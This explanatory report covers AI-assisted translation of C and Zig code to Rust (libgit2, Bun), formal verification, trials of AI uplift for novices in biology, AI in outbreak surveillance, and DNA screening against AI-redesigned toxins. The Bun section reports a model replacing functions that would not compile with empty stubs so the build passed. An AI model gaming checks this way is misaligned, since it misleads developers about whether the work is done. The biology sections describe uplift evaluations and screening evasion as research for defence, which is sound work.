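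One of the teams, at Intel, has published its own results for a second set of 80 C projects, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that forbids unsafe code in the core translation from the start. Temporary wrappers, which may contain unsafe code, connect each translated part to the remaining C so that the tool can test a partly translated program.

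The table compares these results with two earlier tests. The CRUST-Bench scores come from *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025), and the SafeTrans scores come from *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Model | Without repair or feedback | With repair or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUST-Bench, 100 C projects | o1 | 15% | 37% |
| SafeTrans, 2,653 C programs | GPT-4o | 54% | 80% |
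| TRACTOR's second set, 80 C projects | GPT-5.4 | 79% | 88% |
| TRACTOR's second set, 80 C projects | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 94% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the table can't show how much of the rise is due to better models. In all of them, though, letting the model respond to errors raised the score. Some TRACTOR projects have only one test, so a pass can be weak evidence that the translation is correct.

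Arvinte and Cornelius also tried a much larger program, the command-line example of libgit2, a library for managing versions of code, and deliberately left out its tests. For roughly $2,500, Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but other commands crashed immediately. In one place the translation compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, which is memory-safe but always gave the wrong answer. Several file functions were empty placeholders, which also compile.

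Repairs took eight hours of human time and about $6.50 of AI use. The program then ran its benchmark script, and one command that had crashed gave exactly the right output. Developers also needed little time in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025), taking an average of 4.5 hours to finish translations that had failed some tests.

AI may also be able to supply missing tests. The Intel researchers had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the small C libraries, at an average cost of $13 per library. The tests exercised an average of 88% of the branches in the code and guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. Nobody has shown this for a program with millions of lines.

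### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mainly in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer as C does. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port the Zig code to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the size at 535,496 lines, the time at 11 days and the cost at about $165,000, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.)

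Sumner first spent three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. The model then determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of the model worked in parallel. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The first full version had about 16,000 compiler errors. At one stage the model began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, much as in libgit2, and Sumner had to change its instructions. The port was ready to merge when it passed every existing test on all six platforms.

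Sumner counts 19 regressions (things that worked before the port and broke in it), or about one per 28,000 lines. They have all been fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. One regression shows how the change of language helped. The port had copied a mistake from the Zig code, which tried to write one position past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no check to prevent this, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error.

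Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, five weeks after the port was finished. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

The port did not remove every memory error. About 27,000 lines, or 4% of the Rust code, are still in unsafe blocks, and about 20% of Bun is C++. The compiler accepted code that would have freed memory while a C library was still using it, a mistake that the reviewing models caught.

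Bun was also a favourable case. Its tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version, and they make over a million checks. Few old C programs have tests like these. Still, Sumner describes the model as in the same class as Mythos, which had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network only a month earlier. For a well-tested program whose owner has early access, rewriting became cheap at about the same time as that jump in offensive skill.

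### Proving that a program is correct

A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out many more kinds of error. It has four parts:

- The specification states in mathematical language what the program must do. For a sorting program, it might require the output to be in order.
- The program is the code that people will run.
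- The proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tries.
- The checker is a small program that verifies each step of the proof.

If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A model can fail a thousand times and succeed once, and the checker will accept only the correct proof. Chismon finds that most defensive work lacks such a clear signal of success.

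However, the checker can't verify that the specification itself is right. A program that always returns an empty list meets the sorting specification above, because an empty list is in order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools. At that rate, verifying a program the size of Bun would take over 1,200 person-years.

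The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as documented, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proof covers only the kernel, so a medical records program running on seL4 could still have flaws, but the kernel would make it harder for an attacker to get from that program into others.

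AI could make such proofs much less work to produce. *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, tested whether language models could write code from a formal specification and prove that the code met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates aren't directly comparable, and today's models are much stronger. The models were also given finished specifications, which somebody has to write for real software.

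A translation project can use the old program as its specification. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a TRACTOR project that aims to prove formally that the new Rust code behaves exactly like the original C. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than tests, but it would also guarantee that the Rust version keeps the original's logic errors.

### Measuring progress

Five measures would help to track this kind of defence. The table applies them to the two large translations.

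| Measure | Bun | libgit2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exposed code converted | All of the Zig, none of the C++ | All of the translated program |
| Unsafe code left | About 27,000 lines | None before repairs |
| Properties proved | None beyond the compiler's checks | None beyond the compiler's checks |
| AI cost per line | 31 cents | 2 cents |
| Regressions | 19 known, all fixed | Not counted |

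Converting "exposed" code, which handles data from outsiders, matters more than the total amount of code converted. Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages, because hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. If parsers make up 5% of a program's lines, converting them might remove most of the danger while raising the share of lines converted by only five percentage points.

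The costs in the table leave out human labour. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed converting 100 million lines of critical code, and regards human review as the main bottleneck. At Bun's price per line, the AI would cost $31 million. Having people read the converted code at 100 lines an hour would take a million hours and cost $100 million at $100 an hour. Cheaper models alone won't reduce the cost of review, but better tests and proofs could.

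### What a rewrite leaves behind

Logic errors survive a faithful translation into Rust. The missing permission check in BountyBench, which let users delete other people's projects, would be just as dangerous in Rust. Farrukh and colleagues found that some classes of vulnerability in C programs persisted in the Rust versions. Memory safety can also turn a break-in into an outage, because the program stops when a check fails. In November 2025, Rust code at Cloudflare stopped on an error it wasn't written to handle, which led to an outage.

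Attackers who can't find a software flaw can still steal a password or trick an employee. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that AI-driven attacks on people were already widespread, while most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research. They expected AI to favour attackers in the short term, but thought that secure design, together with other coordinated efforts, could eventually give defenders the advantage.

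Many old devices will not benefit from rewriting at all. Some of their processors have no Rust compiler, and code that works directly with hardware needs unsafe blocks even in Rust. Manufacturers have often stopped issuing updates for these devices.

Where an update does exist, people still have to install it. Let $m$ be the share of flaws that are memory errors, $c$ the share of those that a rewrite removes, and $i$ the share of machines running the new version. If the rewrite adds no new flaws, the average reduction in flaws per machine is

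$$m \times c \times i$$

With $m = 0.7$, $c = 0.8$ and $i = 0.5$, this is only 28%. Installing a rewrite is less of a burden than installing patches, because one update removes the whole class of flaw. But a rewrite is a bigger change than a patch, and a cautious hospital may want to test it for months before installing it.

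## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Researchers can test an AI model's hacking skills on real software, but they can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, which range from written questions to laboratory work with harmless materials.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Whether the model knows the answer | The person using the model, and all the work after the answer |
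| Computer-based trials with people | Whether a person with AI answers or plans better | Handwork, and whether the plan would succeed |
| Supervised laboratory trials | Whether a person with AI gets a result at the bench | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and the dangerous organism itself |

The most realistic tests are also the slowest. The largest laboratory trial of novices ran in summer 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after newer models had surpassed the ones it tested.

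### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of written questions is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a 2025 test by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing document released with the model, describes how the test works. Virologists with a PhD or studying for one wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question presents a problem in a laboratory experiment, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

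In the original study, 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on this test, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI's test) | 55.8% |
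| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (SecureBio's test) | 57.8% |

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it would if each statement were scored separately. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 91% correctly would score about 57%.

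Small differences between models' scores mean little. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives results from an older and a newer version of its test software, and the ranking of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reverses between the two. Developers also don't all use the same questions. OpenAI uses 322, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no image.

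Written tests also give clearer results than practical ones. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it exceeded all the expert scores on knowledge tests. Results were less conclusive for tasks the model had to carry out step by step on a computer.

### Novices at a computer

We can't tell from a model's score how well a novice would do with the model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who had several mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

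Novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without it, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. The experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so novices with more time may have had an advantage unrelated to AI.

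The sample was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each.

AI gave no measurable benefit on one of the eight sets, a long virology task on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most important scientific paper for the task, which probably removed much of the work that AI could have saved. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

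Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but it doesn't show how the stricter safeguards of late 2026 would perform.

### Developers' trials of planning

AI companies run similar trials before they release a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

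In April 2026 Anthropic reported two more trials in its system card for Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants who used the older Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical failures. Those who had help from Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3, so a plan can earn more than half of the points and still be likely to fail.

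For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Biology experts developed scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements of uplift, because nobody did the same work without the model.

Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise, in which five biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each was paired with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant disease specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Again, there was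 no comparison group without AI, so we don't know how much the model contributed to the teams' success.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far. One of the organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, but they had no authority over the design.

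The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

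Participants worked alone in a supervised laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They had five tasks and were given goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks together represented the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
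|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. But the interval is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

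The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on this task is significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and none of the other three tasks showed a significant difference. If AI had no effect and the tasks were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant difference among the four.

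Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate AI's effect on a typical task. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the harder tasks. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps and a low probability of a gain of more than 2.6 times.

The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17.) These results are not independent, because if more of one group starts a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at the later steps.

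### Why high scores and small effects can both be true

Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. Suppose a project has three stages, and a novice needs both the right information and enough manual skill to complete each one. AI raises the chance of having the right information from 60% to 90%, but the chance of doing the handwork properly stays at 40%. The chance of completing each stage then rises from 24% to 36%, and the chance of completing all three rises from 1.4% to 4.7%. That chance more than triples, but in a trial with 75 people per group we would expect about one success without AI and three or four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

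The Active Site trial had this problem. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters also expected far more successes than occurred. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true increase to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to 17.5%. Its main result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and somewhat better evidence against a tripling.

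Lack of manual skill can't fully explain the results, though. Growing cells was expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. AI seemed to help more with growing cells than with a task that required participants to choose the right genetic material and other supplies. In that task, the AI group requested supplies sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, which could improve results even if novices' manual skills don't improve.

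Novices also struggle to use models well. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices who could use them scored 25.3%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Using the models better might have helped, but the people who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

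Experts are better able to notice when a model is wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio that avoided both of the novices' difficulties. GPT-5 suggested improvements to a laboratory procedure, trained scientists carried them out, and the model used their results to propose the next changes. A trial with novices can't measure how much such a team would gain.

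The age of the models is another reason for caution. Participants in the Active Site trial started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and combining separate tasks into one project, where AI might help a lot or hardly at all.

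### Which thresholds developers treat as reached

The table shows whether OpenAI and Anthropic treat the lower and upper biological thresholds described earlier as reached.

| Developer | Threshold | Latest model assessed | Treated as reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High (known threats) | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, as a precaution |
| OpenAI | Critical (new threats) | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Anthropic | CB-1 (known weapons) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, "conservatively" |
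| Anthropic | CB-2 (new weapons) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No, but with extra safeguards |

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it was still unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold, according to the news site gentic.news. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift in Anthropic's planning trials contributed to that decision. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1.

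In June 2025, OpenAI expected to reach its lower threshold soon (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, it was treating even the two cheaper models in its GPT-5.6 family as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with experts on four written tests. The expert mark is roughly the score of the top fifth of experts, except on the multiple-choice test, where it is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

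| Test | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Problems in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Problems in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. Astra exceeds the expert mark on three tests with this adjustment and two without it. The adjustment is suitably cautious, but it means training a model to refuse more often can make it look more capable. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to such training.

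OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. Both companies therefore treat the lower threshold as reached mainly because they can't rule out that it has been. Trials have measured uplift in answering questions and planning, but the one large laboratory trial did not establish that novices with AI complete more of the work. The date of a company's decision is therefore a poor estimate of when novices became able to do something new.

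The companies require more positive evidence for the upper thresholds. OpenAI gave Astra four tests that involved predicting the results of unpublished biological experiments, and Astra scored below the provisional marks on all four. Those marks are uncertain because OpenAI set them partly by asking 14 outside experts.

Anthropic can rely less on automated tests. One such test involves designing biological sequences and predicting how they perform, and Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people in the prediction part. The company still judges that the model can't replace a world-leading specialist, because it rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only experts notice. In an outside review, MCNAIR highlights how much this decision depends on tests run by people.

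In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. CB-2 requires the model to replace a team's scarcest expert, so such help alone doesn't cross it.

Gentic.news argues that because such abilities are hard to measure, companies are biased towards concluding that a threshold has not been crossed. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels. Anthropic has in effect created one by restricting access to Mythos 5 and 5.1 for some kinds of biological research without declaring that either model has reached CB-2.

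## How much AI improves early warning of outbreaks

Defence against an epidemic, natural or deliberate, starts with noticing it while it is small. Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data to do this. Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) wants its pandemic hub to detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030, partly with the help of AI.

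Systems that use AI have detected some outbreaks weeks before WHO announced them, but it is much harder to tell what the AI contributed. Most evaluations of early warning test software, data sources and analysts together, whereas the laboratory trial with novices compared people with and without a model.

### Four kinds of biosurveillance

| Method | What it watches | Where AI enters | Main weakness |
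|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reports | News, official notices, social media | Sorting, translating and summarising articles | Someone has to notice the outbreak and write about it |
| Clinical data | Symptoms, test results, diagnoses | Reading doctors' notes and linking related cases | Patients have to seek care |
| Wastewater testing | Chosen viruses in sewage | Separating real trends from noise | It finds only the viruses it tests for |
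| Sequencing everything in a sample | All genetic material, for example in sewage | Recognising unfamiliar sequences that might be dangerous | A new virus makes up a tiny share of the material |

Systems that read reports often use old AI techniques. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance*, a systematic review, compares three of these systems. HealthMap classifies articles with a statistical filter much like a spam filter. BlueDot processes text in 65 languages, has people check the results, and uses airline ticket data to model how a disease might spread. EPIWATCH searches Google News for more than 4,000 terms.

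WHO leads a fourth system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which draws on HealthMap and many other sources. EIOS uses machine learning and language processing to collect and analyse public information, according to *Building the future of public health intelligence*. Staff at health agencies then read the articles it collects and decide which ones matter.

### Measures of early warning

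Four measures describe how well such a system works:

- Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks for which the system raises an alarm.
- False alarms per year is the number of alarms with no outbreak behind them. A 1% chance of a false alarm per district per day sounds low, but in 100 districts it produces 365 a year.
- Detection lead time, as described earlier, is the head start over an existing system.
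- The share of people infected at detection shows how far the disease has spread by then.

Any system can raise alarms earlier if its operators accept weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. One system's lead time over another therefore means little unless both raise about the same number of false alarms.

The last two measures are linked. If infections double every $d$ days, and the share of people infected at detection falls from $s_{\text{old}}$ to $s_{\text{new}}$, then

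$$\text{lead time} = d \times \log_2\frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose infections double every 7 days and a new system detects the disease when 0.1% of people have caught it instead of 1%. The warning comes about 23 days earlier ($7 \times \log_2 10$). In a city of a million people, the response can start after 1,000 infections instead of 10,000.

The same improvement gives less extra warning of a faster-spreading disease, only 10 days if infections double every 3 days. If the new test took 10 days longer to process than the old one, it would still give 13 more days of warning for the slower disease, but none for the faster one.

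### Reading the news, with and without hindsight

The easiest way to evaluate a system is to run it on past outbreaks. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) did this for seasonal flu in 24 countries. It compared sudden changes in the weekly number of flu reports in HealthMap and EIOS with laboratory-confirmed cases. This method detected 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) at some point, but only 22 (9%) within two weeks of their start.

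Even the 9% may be too favourable, because the method used the whole series, including the weeks after each change, which a live system would not have seen when it had to decide. But the systems may do better with a new disease, since the first cases of an ordinary flu season get little news coverage. An analyst who reads the articles also learns more than the number of articles can show.

Other studies have searched old reports for signs of a known epidemic. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* searched EPIWATCH's sources for reports of pneumonia from before officials recognised the outbreak, and *Using open-source intelligence to identify early signals of COVID-19 in Indonesia* describes a similar search. Such a search can show that useful information was available, but not that anyone would have picked it out at the time, since the researchers already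 knew which illness, country and months to look at.

Systems that read reports also miss different events from one another. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) compared several of them on bird flu events from March 2010. Individual systems had a sensitivity of 38–72%, while all of them together reached 93%. At most 24% of any system's signals were relevant. A new AI system could therefore score well alone and still add little for an agency that already uses the others.

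### Live tests in Germany and Korea

*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) tested EIOS during normal work at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. For two weeks in July 2023, the officer on duty read articles from the team's usual 56 sources while an evaluator read articles from over 1,000 sources. The team reported 20 threats in that time.

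| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Threats caught on the day | 15 (75%) | 16 (80%) |
| Articles per threat caught | 76 | 2,222 |

The wider search found one more threat but required 31 times as much reading. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues report a median time gain of half a day, but 11 of the 19 threats that ever appeared in EIOS appeared in both sets of articles on the same day. A language model could now do the extra reading cheaply, but the benefit would still be small. The four threats that neither search found on the day came from restricted official sources.

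The real sensitivity is probably lower than 75–80%, because the 20 threats are only those the team knew about.

AI might save more time after detection. A threat took a median of two days to get from EIOS into the team's report, or one day excluding weekends and other days off. The officers found EIOS easy to use for spotting threats but of little help in documenting and reporting them, tasks that language models do well.

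In Korea, the lead time looks much longer. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight trained staff at the national disease control agency used EIOS from June to October 2023. They narrowed 99,945 articles to 2,844 signals, and then to 425 events that might threaten the country. They detected eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them.

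However, WHO may know about an event well before it posts anything, so the staff did not necessarily know 20 days before WHO did. The 20-day figure also covers only the eight events that the agency found before WHO posted them. The agency learned of seven others from WHO, and it did not recognise another five that WHO posted, perhaps because it judged the risk to Korea differently.

Public reports seem to matter more in Africa. *West African Policy Dialogue* says that EIOS is the first source for about half of all public health events in WHO's African region, and that AI may make it possible to include local radio stations. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), a WHO official credits "epidemic intelligence" with cutting detection time from 7 days to 2. If infections double every week, a response that starts five days earlier begins with 39% fewer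 infections. But epidemic intelligence includes analysts and reporting networks as well as software, so we can't tell how much of the five days is due to AI.

Coverage is also uneven. Ganser and colleagues found that HealthMap caught more outbreaks in more developed countries, and that it did not search for news in the official languages of half the countries they studied. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022*, which used EPIWATCH, warns that differences between regions may reflect how well resourced they are to identify cases rather than how much disease they have.

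None of these studies compares the same analysts with and without AI. An exploratory study by the EU's Joint Research Centre, described in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), came closer. It found that AI can gather scattered information about outbreaks faster than people can by hand, but that the tools need human oversight before agencies use them in practice. Faster reading helps analysts, but it leads to earlier warnings only if reading was causing the delay.

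### Hospital records

China has installed AI software that reads electronic medical records in more than 50,000 health institutions. *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章* (Liu, 2026), a China Youth Daily article, quotes an official who says the time from diagnosis to report has fallen from 5.2 hours to 3.7. If infections double every week, they grow by only 0.6% in the 1.5 hours saved. The software could help much more by catching cases that doctors would have missed or forgotten to report, and the official says such omissions have become rarer.

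Shanghai uses data from this software to look for pneumonia of unknown cause. An AI agent checks for more than 20 warning signs, such as several members of a household going to different hospitals with unexplained pneumonia. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it identified over 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia and flagged about 1,700 as possible risks, all of which investigators ruled out.

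That is about five flagged cases a day, which a large city can probably manage. Investigators dismissed one alarm, about three patients in the same residential community, in less than 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). But we can't estimate the system's sensitivity from these results, because there was no known outbreak for it to detect or miss.

Liu also reports that cases in the 2024 pilot took an average of 7 days from detection to resolution, compared with 25 days for a bird flu outbreak in 2013. This comparison is unfair to the older methods because dismissing a false alarm takes less time than dealing with a real outbreak.

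Simpler statistics can work well on health data too. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 34 studies, mostly of systems that track symptoms. In one of them, from 2003, New York's ambulance dispatch records gave two to three weeks' warning of flu-like illness. To show that AI improves early warning, researchers would have to test it and an older method on the same records, with the same number of false alarms.

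Zhang's pooled estimate is that 36% of alarms were real, but results from individual studies range from 5.6% for Ebola in Sierra Leone to 95.3% for a system in Yemen. Because the range is so wide, the average is a poor predictor of what share of a new system's alarms will be real.

### Sequencing everything in sewage

Sewage contains traces of viruses even from people who never see a doctor. Sequencing all the genetic material in it could in principle reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project, works on this method as part of a US network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents 1,206 samples that the network collected between December 2023 and December 2025 from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Sequencing each sample produced about a billion pairs of short genetic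 fragments.

CASPER's results followed the trends that conventional sewage tests and clinics had found for COVID-19, flu and RSV, another respiratory virus. They also showed, for both the COVID-19 virus and norovirus, how variants replaced one another across the country. These results are encouraging because an earlier study, *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, had found untargeted sequencing too insensitive for tracking viruses through their genomes. But other tests already track the viruses in CASPER's results, and a new virus would be much rarer at first.

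Suppose, as an invented example, that when 1% of people have caught a new virus, one in every 100 million sequenced fragments comes from it. A sample of a billion fragments then contains ten from the virus on average. When only 0.1% have caught it, the average is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. If analysts need ten fragments to be convinced, they have to sequence ten times as much or, if infections double weekly, wait 23 days. An AI model that could recognise a dangerous virus from a single fragment would give warning most of those 23 days earlier without extra sequencing.

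Current AI models of DNA and proteins raise far too many false alarms for early warning of outbreaks. *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, a small project by Amanfu with Apart Research, tested such models on 4,060 toxin and harmless sequences. With one false alarm per hundred harmless sequences, the DNA model alone detected 72% of the toxins, and a combination of two models detected 85.8%. At that false alarm rate, a billion harmless fragments would set off 10 million false alarms. The models would probably do even worse on short fragments, which contain less information than whole genes.

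Analysts could ignore most of these alarms by waiting until related fragments turn up repeatedly, but waiting uses up part of the lead time.

### Screening DNA orders before and after an update

Defenders can also act before an outbreak begins. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence codes for a dangerous protein. AI can redesign such proteins in ways the software may not recognise. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured how well the software detected redesigned proteins before and after its makers updated it. Studies that measure attack and defence on the same material are rare in biology.

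Researchers used AI to design roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

| Sequences | Before the updates | After the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original proteins | Nearly all flagged | n/a |
| All AI variants | About 23% flagged by one tool | 72% flagged on average |
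| Variants more likely to work | n/a | 97% flagged on average |

The figures for all variants come from *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025), and the 97% comes from the researchers' preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The difference between 23% and 72% doesn't measure the improvement, since one figure is for a single tool and the other is an average. The 97% matters most for safety because a variant that no longer works is harmless, but it relies on computer predictions of which variants would work.

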